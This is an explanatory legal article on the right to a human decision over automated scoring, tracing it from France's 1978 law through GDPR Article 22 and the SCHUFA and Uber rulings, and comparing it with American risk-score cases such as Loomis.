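# The legal right to a human decision: its origins in the GDPR and American criminal-justice reform

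## What a right to a human decision is

A right to a human decision is a person's legal claim to have a human make, or on request remake, a consequential decision about them, such as whether they get a loan or go to prison. The best-known version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, in effect since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes on its own. American law has no provision as broad. In the United States, the idea grew mostly out of disputes over the statistical scores that judges consult when they set bail or sentence defendants, and its legal basis is spread across constitutional guarantees, court rulings and individual statutes.

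### A loan and a sentence

In July 2015 a man from a thinly populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, but the lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused. When he asked why, the company first said it owed him no reasons, then that it had relied on a statistical score from an outside service, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* (2019). The company never looked into his income. He had no record of missed payments, so the scoring system used his age, sex, mother tongue and place of residence, and gave points according to how common bad credit records were in each group. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

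In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ruled that this was discrimination, ordered the company to stop and threatened it with a fine of €100,000. In a statement published by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the country's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman called it the first legal decision on discrimination in automated lending and added that other creditors appeared to use similar scoring. The ruling concerned the factors used in the score, so a clerk who applied the same points table by hand would also have broken the law. A different authority later took up the separate question of whether a human should have taken part. In April 2019, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), Finland's privacy regulator classed the lender's online credit service as automated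 decision-making covered by Article 22 and ordered the company to tell a complainant how the system worked.

The American case began in La Crosse County, Wisconsin. Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge ordered a background report, which included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that the company Northpointe designed to help corrections departments place and supervise offenders. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to rate the person from one to ten for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether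 to send an offender to prison. The judge nonetheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation, and imposed consecutive terms totaling six years in confinement and five under supervision. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence on the ground that the scores had not been determinative, meaning that they were not the deciding factor.

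### Software that decides and software that advises

An automated decision is one made by software. The software may follow fixed rules written by people or apply a model learned from past data. A risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, miss a court date or fail to repay. Both men had risk scores, which were based on comparisons with similar people. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that COMPAS compares information about an offender with data on a similar group, and does not predict the specific likelihood that the particular offender will commit another crime.

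European law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as reliability or behaviour. Profiling and automated decisions overlap, but either can occur without the other. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, an advisory body of European regulators, illustrates the difference with speeding fines in its official *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). A system that fines drivers purely on speed camera evidence makes automated decisions without necessarily profiling anyone. If it tracks a driver's habits over time and sets the fine accordingly, it does both. If a bank's staff consult a credit score but decide on a mortgage themselves, the bank has profiled the borrower but has not automated the decision.

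The guidelines illustrate the more important distinction with two versions of an online loan application. In the first, a human decides whether to lend after reading a profile compiled by a computer. In the second, an algorithm decides, and the applicant gets the answer without any prior and meaningful human assessment. Only the second decision is "solely automated", the GDPR's term for a decision in which no human takes a real part. The Finnish refusal appears to have been solely automated. Loomis's sentence clearly was not, since a judge heard argument, weighed several factors and gave reasons.

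Many real decisions are partly human and partly automated. If a loan officer sees two hundred scores a day and has never departed from one, a human formally decides, but the score determines every outcome. Lawyers therefore ask for meaningful human involvement, which means participation by someone with the authority, competence and information to change the result. People also shape every machine decision. Programmers must choose in advance what a scoring tool will predict, and somebody at the Finnish scoring service must have accepted that a customer's mother tongue would affect the score.

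### One name for two bodies of law

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, did the most to establish the practice of treating the European and American material as a single subject. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he took Article 22 and the American rulings on risk scores as versions of one claim, that a person who stands to receive a benefit or suffer coercion is entitled to a decision from a human and not from a purely automated process. He found the claim strikingly underdeveloped, because no jurisdiction had said precisely what the right entails, justified it clearly or worked out which decisions it should govern. Huq does not advocate the right, and most of his article argues that the usual justifications for it fail. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, still judged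 Huq's article the most significant systematic treatment of the question.

The two bodies of law apply in different areas. As Huq points out, the American version has had most of its influence in criminal justice, whereas the GDPR excludes criminal matters and applies mainly to private organisations. A European defendant in Loomis's position would have had to rely on a separate EU directive on data in law enforcement. An American refused credit by software cannot plead due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes life, liberty or property, because that guarantee binds governments and not private lenders.

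### Four forms of the right

People are involved in every automated system, so Huq suggests that claims to a human decision are better understood as claims about when a human takes part. Forms of the right differ mainly in that timing and in how much they require of the person they protect.

The strictest form of the right is a ban. A French statute of 1978 barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's conduct on automatic processing that described the person's profile or personality. A ban makes a decision without a human unlawful, so a human is involved from the start, and the person concerned need not ask for one or even know that software was available. Unless the law makes an exception, that person also cannot choose an automated decision, which may matter to someone who expects worse treatment from an official.

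An opt-out lets a person ask for a human before the decision is made. In 2022 the White House published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a nonbinding policy document that said people should be able to refuse automated systems "in favor of a human alternative" where appropriate. People can use an opt-out only if they know in time that software will decide. The Finnish borrower learned about the scoring only after it had gone against him, so an opt-out could have helped him only if the lender also had to tell him beforehand. It is not always clear which form a law takes. Huq describes Article 22 as an opt-out on its face, while the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party reads the same sentence as a general prohibition.

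Under human review, the software's decision takes effect, and anyone who objects can have a person reconsider it. Where the GDPR permits solely automated decisions under a contract or with a person's consent, it requires at least this much, which it calls human intervention. An American bill of 2019, the Online Privacy Act, would have obliged companies to offer a similar mechanism for some decisions with serious privacy effects. Huq illustrates the value of review with a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, lost her chance of federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check, and the mistake emerged only when someone examined the result. Review requires less human work than a ban, since most people will never ask for it. For the same reason, errors that nobody contests go uncorrected, and reviewers see the software's answer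 before they begin.

Finally, a law can assign the decision to a particular kind of official, such as a judge or a jury. Software may then inform the decision but not make it. The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in criminal trials, and Huq reasons that if a judge may not usurp the jury's role, a machine may not either. The ruling in Loomis's case comes close to this form because it lets the sentencing judge consider the score as long as the score does not decide the sentence. The person gains an identifiable official who answers for the outcome and whose reasons a higher court can examine. The rule does not by itself limit how heavily that official relies on the machine.

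One statute can combine these forms. According to Huq, Italy's 2003 data-protection code banned judicial decisions based solely on automated processing and gave people a right to object when private bodies made decisions that way.

### Explanation and oversight

A right to a human decision can exist without a right to an explanation, and vice versa. A lender could fully explain how its software refused a loan and still not let a human reconsider the refusal. Human decision-makers also often give no reasons. Huq's examples, which The Regulatory Review quotes, include police stops in the street and the US Supreme Court's refusals to hear a case.

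The GDPR deals with explanation and human intervention in different places. Articles 13 to 15 require the controller (the body that decides why and how personal data are processed) to give the data subject (the person the data are about) "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions of the Article 22 type. Article 22 requires safeguards for many of those decisions: human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a chance to contest the outcome. It does not mention an explanation, but Recital 71, in the preamble, does. Recitals are not binding in themselves but help in interpreting the law, according to ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*. Scholars have disagreed over whether these passages together create a right to an explanation.

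Two German fines show the difference in practice. In September 2025 Hamburg's data-protection commissioner announced a €492,000 fine on a financial company whose software had rejected credit-card applications from several customers with good credit (HmbBfDI, *Zwischenbilanz 2025*, 2025). The company had not adequately explained the refusals when the customers asked. Berlin's commissioner had earlier fined a bank €300,000 on similar grounds, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Neither regulator cited the absence of a human as the reason for its fine. Still, an explanation makes human review more useful, because applicants who do not know why they were refused can hardly tell the reviewer what to check.

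A right to a human decision belongs to an individual, who can invoke it in a single case, whereas a general duty of human oversight falls on the makers and operators of a system and concerns the system as a whole. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for instance, requires the makers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that people can supervise them in use and step in. A supervisor might satisfy such a duty by watching error rates across ten thousand loan decisions without opening any of the applications.

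### Courts and legislation on the two sides

Each American state has its own courts, which operate alongside a separate federal system. State courts try most crimes. Loomis's case began in a Wisconsin county trial court, called a circuit court, and went to the state's court of appeals, which referred the constitutional question to the Wisconsin Supreme Court without deciding it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court is the final authority on Wisconsin law, but the US Supreme Court can overrule it on the meaning of the federal Constitution, including due process. The Wisconsin court's decisions bind only Wisconsin courts, though judges elsewhere may find them persuasive, so a limit on risk scores in one state may not exist in another.

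The GDPR is a European Union regulation, so it applies as law in every member state without action by national parliaments. It replaced a 1995 directive that had already required member states to create a right much like the one in Article 22. A directive sets a result that each state must reach through its own legislation, so the rules can differ between countries. National authorities, such as those in Finland and Germany, enforce the GDPR with fines, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what it means.

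## How European law came to restrict machine decisions

### The French law of 1978

The European right goes back to a French law of 6 January 1978 on computing, files and civil liberties. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* had revealed a government project called SAFARI, which would have linked the files of different government agencies through each person's national identification number. The revelation caused an outcry, and the government appointed a commission on computing and liberties. The commission's 1975 report, usually called the Tricot report after its rapporteur, Bernard Tricot, led to the bill that Parliament finished work on in December 1977.

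The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), opens with a declaration that computing must serve every citizen and not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. Article 2 sets a stricter rule for courts than for everybody else. A court decision that involves an appraisal of human conduct may not be based on any automated processing that defines the person's profile or personality. For administrative and private decisions of this kind, such processing may not be the *sole* basis. A ministry or a bank could therefore use a computed profile as long as something else also supported its decision. Huq, who describes the law as a prohibition on official profiling, notes that it extended to administrative decisions but does not mention private decisions or the word "sole".

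As written, the French rule for courts was stricter than the one the Wisconsin Supreme Court adopted in Loomis's case. A French judge who cited a risk score as one of the grounds for a sentence would probably have violated Article 2, even if there were many other grounds.

Article 3 of the same law gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. So from the start, the limit on machine decisions came with a right to an explanation.

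Norway was already calculating housing benefits by "fully automated legal decision-making" in 1972, according to the law professor Malcolm Langford in *Taming the Digital Leviathan* (2020), though other accounts describe the scheme as highly but not totally automated. Such a calculation would probably have fallen outside the French law, because working out what a household is owed does not involve appraising anyone's conduct or describing a personality. The French legislators were targeting automated judgments of character, and European law kept this narrow focus until 2016.

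### The Commission's drafts of 1990 and 1992

Few countries copied France at first. Portugal passed a similar provision in 1991 and Spain in 1992. The idea spread because the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, included it in a proposal for common data-protection rules, the *Commission Communication on the protection of individuals* (1990). In the bill it later sent to the Assemblée nationale to bring French law into line with the resulting rules, the French government remarked that France had done much to inspire the European text. The wording of the 1990 draft supports this, since it is close to a translation of the French rule for administrative and private decisions, though it leaves out the stricter rule for courts.

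| Text | Decisions covered | Limit on the machine | What the processing does |
|---|---|---|---|
| French law, 1978 (courts) | Court decisions appraising conduct | May not be a basis | Defines a profile or personality |
| French law, 1978 (others) | Administrative and private decisions appraising conduct | May not be the sole basis | Defines a profile or personality |
| Commission draft, 1990 | Administrative and private decisions assessing conduct | May not be the sole basis | Defines a profile or personality |
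| Commission draft, 1992 | Administrative and private decisions that adversely affect the person | May not be the sole basis | Defines a personality profile |
| Directive, 1995 | Decisions with legal or significant effects | May not be the sole basis | Evaluates aspects such as creditworthiness or conduct |
| GDPR, 2016 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | May not be the sole basis | Any automated processing, including profiling |

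The Commission gave a different reason for the provision in each of its two drafts. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), the leading early study of the provision, quotes both. In 1990 the Commission wrote that it wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them. It argued that powerful institutions held extensive profiles of individuals, and that anyone they judged solely on a "data shadow" would lose any ability to influence the outcome.

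By 1992 the Commission's concern had shifted to the human decision-maker. It wrote that software output has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. The Commission explained that the draft therefore prohibited users from strictly applying a system's results. Data processing could assist a decision, but human judgment had to play a part. An employer would break the rule by rejecting an applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test, or by using such a test alone to rank all the applicants.

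The Commission also explained what the rule did not cover. Sending a brochure to people selected by computer was not an adverse decision, and a cash machine that refused money to a customer over the credit limit was not applying a personality profile. A bank could approve loans on an automatic score alone, but if the score was negative it had to protect the applicant's interests, for instance by delaying its final answer until someone had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case. This is recognisably the later safeguard of human intervention, which the Finnish borrower lacked.

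The European Parliament wanted to allow automated decisions wherever the person consented. The Commission refused, arguing that consent does not protect people when the two sides are unequal, as a job-seeker and an employer are. It accepted an exception for contracts, but only if the person got what they had asked for or had other safeguards. The GDPR later added an exception for consent.

### Article 15 of the 1995 directive

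The rule became binding on member states as Article 15 of the European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995). Member states had to give every person the right not to be subject to a decision that produced legal effects or significantly affected the person, if it was "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects". The directive gave performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct as examples of these aspects.

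Bygrave broke this sentence into four conditions: there had to be a decision, it had to have legal or significant effects, it had to rest solely on automated processing, and the processing had to be meant to evaluate aspects of the person. If any condition failed, so did the right, so he compared it to a "house of cards" that ordinary data practices of the time could easily topple.

The meaning of each condition was also uncertain. In 2000 it was unclear whether changing a web page's advertisements to suit a visitor's browsing history counted as a "decision", though Bygrave thought it did. If "solely" meant that no human had contributed at all, the right would never apply, since people write the programs. He therefore proposed a looser test, under which a decision is solely automated if nobody actively assesses the computer's result before it becomes official, even if the decision is issued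 in an official's name. It was clear that "personal aspects" covered a bank's analysis of someone's payment history but not the fact that an account was empty. There was disagreement about pensions that software grants or refuses on income and assets alone. Bygrave saw solid grounds for including them, while a Norwegian official report had concluded the opposite.

Bygrave also found the exception for contracts odd, because it rested on the assumption that people who get what they ask for cannot be harmed. An automated service might offer a borrower a loan on terms that look good, but ignore facts that would have qualified the borrower for a larger and cheaper one. If the borrower accepts, the exception applies. In his reading, even someone who met every condition and exercised the right successfully gained little, because the company had to review its criteria critically but did not have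 to change them or add others.

Bygrave still supported Article 15. He thought it established an important principle, that a fully automated assessment of someone's character should not be the only ground for a decision that seriously affects them, and he wanted data-protection laws around the world to include it.

The directive let member states decide how to implement the right, and their laws differed. Belgium prohibited automated decisions outright. Norway, which is outside the EU but passed similar legislation, allowed them unless the person objected. Italy prohibited them in courts but let private bodies make them unless the person objected. An automated loan refusal could therefore be unlawful from the outset in Belgium but lawful in Norway until the applicant objected.

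Hardly anyone tested these laws in court. Researchers at FIDIS, a European research network on digital identity, looked for case law on Article 15 and found none. Huq cites a later survey that found a single German decision, in which the court held that credit-scoring systems fell outside the article. Since the article lists creditworthiness as an example, the ruling suggests that its protection was easy to defeat.

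### How much the history explains

Huq finds "scant guidance" in this history on how to understand or justify a right to a human decision, because there is little evidence of the concerns behind Article 15. Bygrave reports one reason, that automation may reduce the role people play in shaping decisions, but Huq dismisses it as a tautology because saying that machine decisions are bad because they involve fewer humans only restates the rule.

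The drafting record is better than that. CIPIL, a law research centre at Cambridge, indexes the directive's preparatory papers, which run to many hundreds of pages from July 1990 onwards and include minutes of working parties, notes from national delegations and comments from the banking industry. More importantly, the Commission's two explanations, which Bygrave quotes at length, are real reasons. The charge of tautology also depends on where Huq ends his quotation. He stops at "decision-making processes", but in the 2000 version of the article the sentence continues "that affect them". The sentence is therefore about the applicants and employees whom a decision concerns, not human decision-makers in general. It claims that they lose a chance to influence what happens to them, which may be false but is not a tautology.

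Huq's complaint is stronger if he means that the Commission's reasons do not justify the rule. A clerk who decides from a paper file without meeting the applicant also judges a data shadow, and nothing in Article 15 prevented that. The reason given in 1992 is stranger still, because if officials trust computers too much, it is hard to see why putting an official in front of the computer should help. The rule makes sense only on the Commission's own reading, in which an official who strictly applies the machine's result has not made a human decision. The drafters never meant a human signature to be enough, so the history offers some guidance on a point that still causes difficulty.

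Meg Leta Jones, a scholar of technology law, looks beyond the drafting papers for an explanation in *The Right to a Human in the Loop* (2017). She compares European and American laws on computerised data from their beginnings and finds two different ideas of what automation does to people. European lawmakers treated automated processing as a threat to the dignity of the person whom the data describe, so they gave that person a claim to human involvement. American policy encouraged full automation because a computer seemed fairer and more objective than a prejudiced official.

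The contrast fits the Commission's 1992 explanation well. The appearance of objectivity, which counted in favour of computers in Jones's American account, was what worried the Commission. The contrast also fits the "safe harbor" agreement on transfers of personal data, which the EU and the United States concluded in 2000. The agreement did not include the principle of Article 15, although European regulators had said that it should.

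However, dignity is less prominent in the record than Jones's account might suggest. In the passages Bygrave quotes, the Commission wrote about influence and responsibility, and Bygrave infers a concern for dignity from them. Only a few European countries had a similar right before the directive, and Norway was automating its housing benefits before France had legislated. A tradition of concern for dignity may explain why the French idea met so little resistance when the Commission took it up, but it does not explain why the idea was French or why most of Europe had no such right.

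### What changed in 2016

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and its Article 22 replaced Article 15 of the directive. On its face, Article 22 is broader because the processing no longer has to be meant to evaluate personal aspects, and profiling is now only an example. In many cases, a person who objects to an automated decision also has an express right to human intervention, whereas the directive had mentioned only arrangements for putting one's point of view.

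The larger change was in enforcement. The directive had left penalties to national law, but under the GDPR, a company that violates people's rights, including those in Article 22, risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The GDPR also applies directly, so an applicant in Oslo or Brussels relies on the same wording. It covers companies outside Europe that offer goods or services to people in the EU, so American platforms such as Google and Facebook must comply. Under the earlier safe harbor agreement, an American company could receive Europeans' data without accepting a limit like Article 22's on its decisions.

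In a later book chapter, *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, Bygrave sees considerable potential in the new rules but finds them "overly narrow and ambiguous" on their own. He suspects that more general legal principles may do more to restrain automated decisions.

### Police, courts and passenger data

The GDPR excludes criminal matters, but the EU adopted a companion law for police and criminal justice, Directive 2016/680, on the same day as the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive has its own rule on automated decisions. Writers who compare Europe with the United States often wrongly conclude from the GDPR's exclusion that European law left crime out.

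Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless EU or national law authorises such decisions. Any law that does so must provide appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention from the authority responsible. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as race, religion, political opinions or health, suitable measures must also protect the person's rights and interests. Member states must also prohibit profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, and they cannot authorise exceptions.

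This article is in some respects tougher than Article 22. It is plainly a ban, so a suspect need not object to benefit from it, and it has no exceptions for contracts or consent, which would make little sense between a suspect and the police. But a legislature can lift the ban by passing a law that includes a right to human intervention. The ban also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a European defendant in Loomis's position would probably have gained nothing from it.

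In 2018 the Assemblée nationale adopted an act adapting France's 1978 data protection law to the GDPR and Directive 2016/680. The act kept the existing rule that judges may not base a decision that appraises someone's conduct on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality, even if the decision also has other grounds.

The EU's highest court has since gone further for one kind of police data, the booking records of air passengers. Another 2016 directive requires airlines to send these records to a special unit in each country. The unit's computers compare them with police databases and with preset criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The directive requires staff to review every match individually by non-automated means, and authorities may not rely on the automated processing alone to make a decision that seriously harms a passenger.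 The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, the Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. According to figures before the court, human reviewers in 2018 and 2019 rejected the matches for at least five out of every six people the automated processing had identified. The court accepted that a system with so many errors could still be suitable for its purpose, but only if the human check that followed worked properly.

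The court therefore required member states to give reviewers clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for judging whether a match points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated processing discriminates. Units must document their reviews so that others can later verify that they acted lawfully. If the reviewer and the computer reach different results, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's. The court also ruled out machine-learning systems that can change their own assessment criteria without human intervention, because the directive requires criteria fixed in advance. It added that the opacity of such systems could make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match, and so prevent the reviewer from checking it.

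Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work so that they can decide whether to go to court, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves during the administrative procedure. If a passenger sues, both the judge and the passenger must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria and how the program applied them. The passenger, but not the judge, may be denied this access where state security is at risk.

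## When Article 22 of the GDPR applies

Article 22(1) covers a "decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted this sentence in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*, a dispute over a German credit score. Lawyers usually call it the SCHUFA case, after the agency that produced the score. The court found three conditions in the sentence: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. As under the 1995 directive, the right applies only if all three are met.

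### A decision

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71 says that a decision "may include a measure" and gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. In both, a single organisation runs the software and rejects the applicant, so it is clear who decided and when. The SCHUFA case was harder because one company calculated the score and another refused the loan.

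SCHUFA is a private company that tells banks and other businesses how creditworthy consumers are. Its scores estimate, for example, how likely a person is to repay a loan. Like the scores in the Finnish and Wisconsin cases, they are based on comparisons with similar people. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not say which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

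In October 2018 OQ complained to the data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which noticed a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had made no decision. The lender could not explain the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court therefore asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result.

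The CJEU held that a credit score could itself be a decision under Article 22. It found that the concept of a decision includes a calculated probability that someone will meet their payments. It treated the score as based solely on automated processing because scoring is a form of profiling. On the score's effects, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The CJEU added that if the score counted only as a preparatory step, companies could circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

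The court did not ask whether anyone at the lender had read OQ's file. Under its reasoning, human involvement at the lender matters only indirectly, because the scores are less decisive if employees often depart from them.

The judgment also settled an older dispute over whether Article 22 is a ban or a right that individuals must invoke. When European regulators published draft guidance in 2017, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2017), an industry-backed think tank, objected that it was a right. The CJEU held that it is "a prohibition in principle", which a company can break even if nobody has invoked it. An agency whose scores largely determine the outcome of loan applications therefore acts unlawfully unless an exception in Article 22(2) applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided a valid exception, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores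 but not their calculation.

#### How strongly a lender must rely on the score

The judgment describes the necessary reliance on the score in three ways: the lender "draws strongly" on it, a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases", and the score plays "a determining role". These are different standards. A bank whose formula gives the score half the weight draws on it strongly, but may still lend to many people who score badly. In *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, Cloisters, a set of London barristers, treats the weight of the score as particularly significant for the judgment. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, takes the judgment to cover a third party that bases its decision on the score "in a decisive way", which is closer to the stricter standards. The choice matters in practice because "draws strongly"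 might cover most commercial credit scores, whereas "a determining role" might cover only those that lenders use as a cut-off.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court used almost the same word in Loomis's case, when it allowed a judge to consider a risk score that was not determinative. Neither court said how to measure whether a score is determinative.

A bank's refusal rate can overstate how much its decisions depend on credit scores. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Many of them will also have low incomes or unpaid debts, and a loan officer who never saw the scores might have refused 85 of them anyway. The refusal rate therefore does not show how many of the refusals the scores caused. The CJEU did not have to address this problem because it took the facts from the Wiesbaden court, as it does whenever a national court refers a question. A court hearing the next dispute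 will have to establish for itself how the lender behaves.

Whether the agency has made an automated decision also depends on how lenders use its score, which the agency does not control and may not know. If it sells the same score to two banks, and one refuses everybody below a threshold while the other treats the score as a minor consideration, the agency has apparently made an automated decision about the first bank's applicants but not about the second's.

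It is also unclear whether the ruling covers a bank that calculates its own scores. The court's broad definition of a decision would include an internal score. But its argument about circumvention concerned cases with three parties, and no similar gap in protection arises when the bank itself holds the information the applicant wants. The safer reading is that when a bank uses an internal score, the decision is its answer to the applicant, and the dispute is over whether a human really took part in that decision.

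#### After SCHUFA

National authorities have since applied Article 22 to other scores. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists several rulings. In September 2025 Austria's data-protection authority found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful under the article. In November a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on potential customers before visiting their homes. The Berlin case shows that disputes over credit scores now extend beyond lenders.

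Similar difficulties arise within a single organisation when a process has several stages. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) advises organisations to identify the step that "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the effect on the person. Suppose an employer receives 1,000 job applications, its software rejects 900, and a manager interviews the remaining 100 applicants. The software made the decision about the 900, however conscientious the manager is. The ICO warns that a human involved at some point in a system's life does not necessarily provide meaningful review.

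### Based solely on automated processing

Under the GDPR guidelines that the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party finalised in February 2018, a decision can be "solely" automated even if a person handled the file. Bygrave had proposed much the same reading of the word in the 1995 directive. The guidelines say that a company cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies computer-generated profiles to people without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight counts only if it is more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If software makes a recommendation and a person takes other factors into account before deciding, the decision is not solely automated.

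*Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions* (Veale and Edwards, 2018) analysed the regulators' draft guidelines and found that they seemed at times to make or extend rules instead of interpreting them. It included their treatment of "solely" among the less explored areas they had entered. The criticism has merit, since Article 22(1) does not mention the authority or competence that the guidelines expect of a human reviewer, and the guidelines do not bind courts. The CJEU's SCHUFA judgment did not settle whether a reviewer needs either, because it considered the agency's scoring and not the work of a human reviewer.

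Still, the alternative would make the article almost useless, and other authorities have followed the Working Party. The Dutch regulator's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) equates a solely automated decision with one that lacks meaningful human intervention. British law now expressly defines such decisions similarly, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*.

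#### What a real reviewer needs

The AEPD has expanded the Working Party's few sentences into a more detailed test. First, the person involved must have the authority to change the outcome. For example, when a prisoner applies for parole, the report on the prisoner may include a computed prediction of reoffending. A prison officer who handles the papers cannot change the prediction or the judge's decision, so the officer's involvement does not count. The person must also be competent in the subject. Only a health professional in the relevant specialty can properly dispute an automated diagnosis, and that person also needs to know the system's limits.

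The Spanish authority adds conditions that the Working Party did not state explicitly. The reviewer must be independent, which is doubtful if the employer limits how many results staff may dispute or penalises those who do. The reviewer must also be able to intervene before the decision takes effect, which may be impossible when software refuses someone a seat on a flight that is about to leave. Finally, the reviewer must have enough time. The AEPD calculates that an employee who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute.

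The Dutch regulator went further in its 2025 draft, which, as PPC Land describes it, says reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use that authority when a case calls for it. A bank could give every loan officer the formal power to overrule a score, good training and plenty of time, and still fall short of this standard if the officers approved every result without thought.

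Outsiders can rarely check whether a company meets these requirements. A rejected applicant sees a letter and perhaps a signature. Only the company has the evidence of whether somebody spent twenty minutes on the file or two seconds, such as its internal instructions, workloads and records of overruled results. The Working Party tells companies to record the degree of human involvement when they assess the risks of their processing, but the GDPR does not require them to publish that assessment. A regulator can demand such records, but an applicant usually has to persuade a court that there is something to look for. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal, and it decided a dispute between Uber and some of its drivers.

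#### Uber and Ola

The drivers worked in London and, supported by a trade union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union, sued in Amsterdam for information from Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court decided two cases involving Uber and one involving Ola. The Ola ruling was the first in the Netherlands to recognise a right to have the logic of a fully automated decision explained (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021).

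In one of the Uber cases, the company had permanently closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that software only raised the first suspicion, and that a specialised team then investigated and two of its members had to agree before an account was closed. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court accepted from this explanation that humans had been meaningfully involved.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a different result on 4 April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes the case, which involved four drivers. Uber's software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and its internal protocols required the team to examine other facts. For three of the drivers, the court found that Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced the decision. There was no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. The court concluded that the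 decisions were solely automated and that Uber had violated Article 22.

WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the investigating team was in Kraków and that, in the court's view, Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team talked to a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, says the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on a "human in the loop".

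The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the driver did not dispute this. The court considered that enough to make real human intervention plausible.

The two courts heard much the same description of Uber's procedure. The lower court accepted a description of what staff were supposed to do, whereas the appeal court wanted evidence of what they had done in these cases. That helps drivers, who cannot observe the staff in Kraków. But an interview is only indirect evidence that a person influenced the decision. A company could interview a driver and then apply the software's result regardless, while a reviewer who never spoke to the driver might study the trip records and reject half the cases the software flagged. The Working Party's guidelines do not require a conversation. A company that wants to be safe after this judgment therefore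 has a reason both to interview people and to record when its staff disagree with the software.

In its three judgments, the appeal court ruled on closed accounts and also treated several other practices as automated decisions: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and estimating the probability that a driver was committing fraud. A human could not plausibly have reviewed each ride before the app offered it to a driver.

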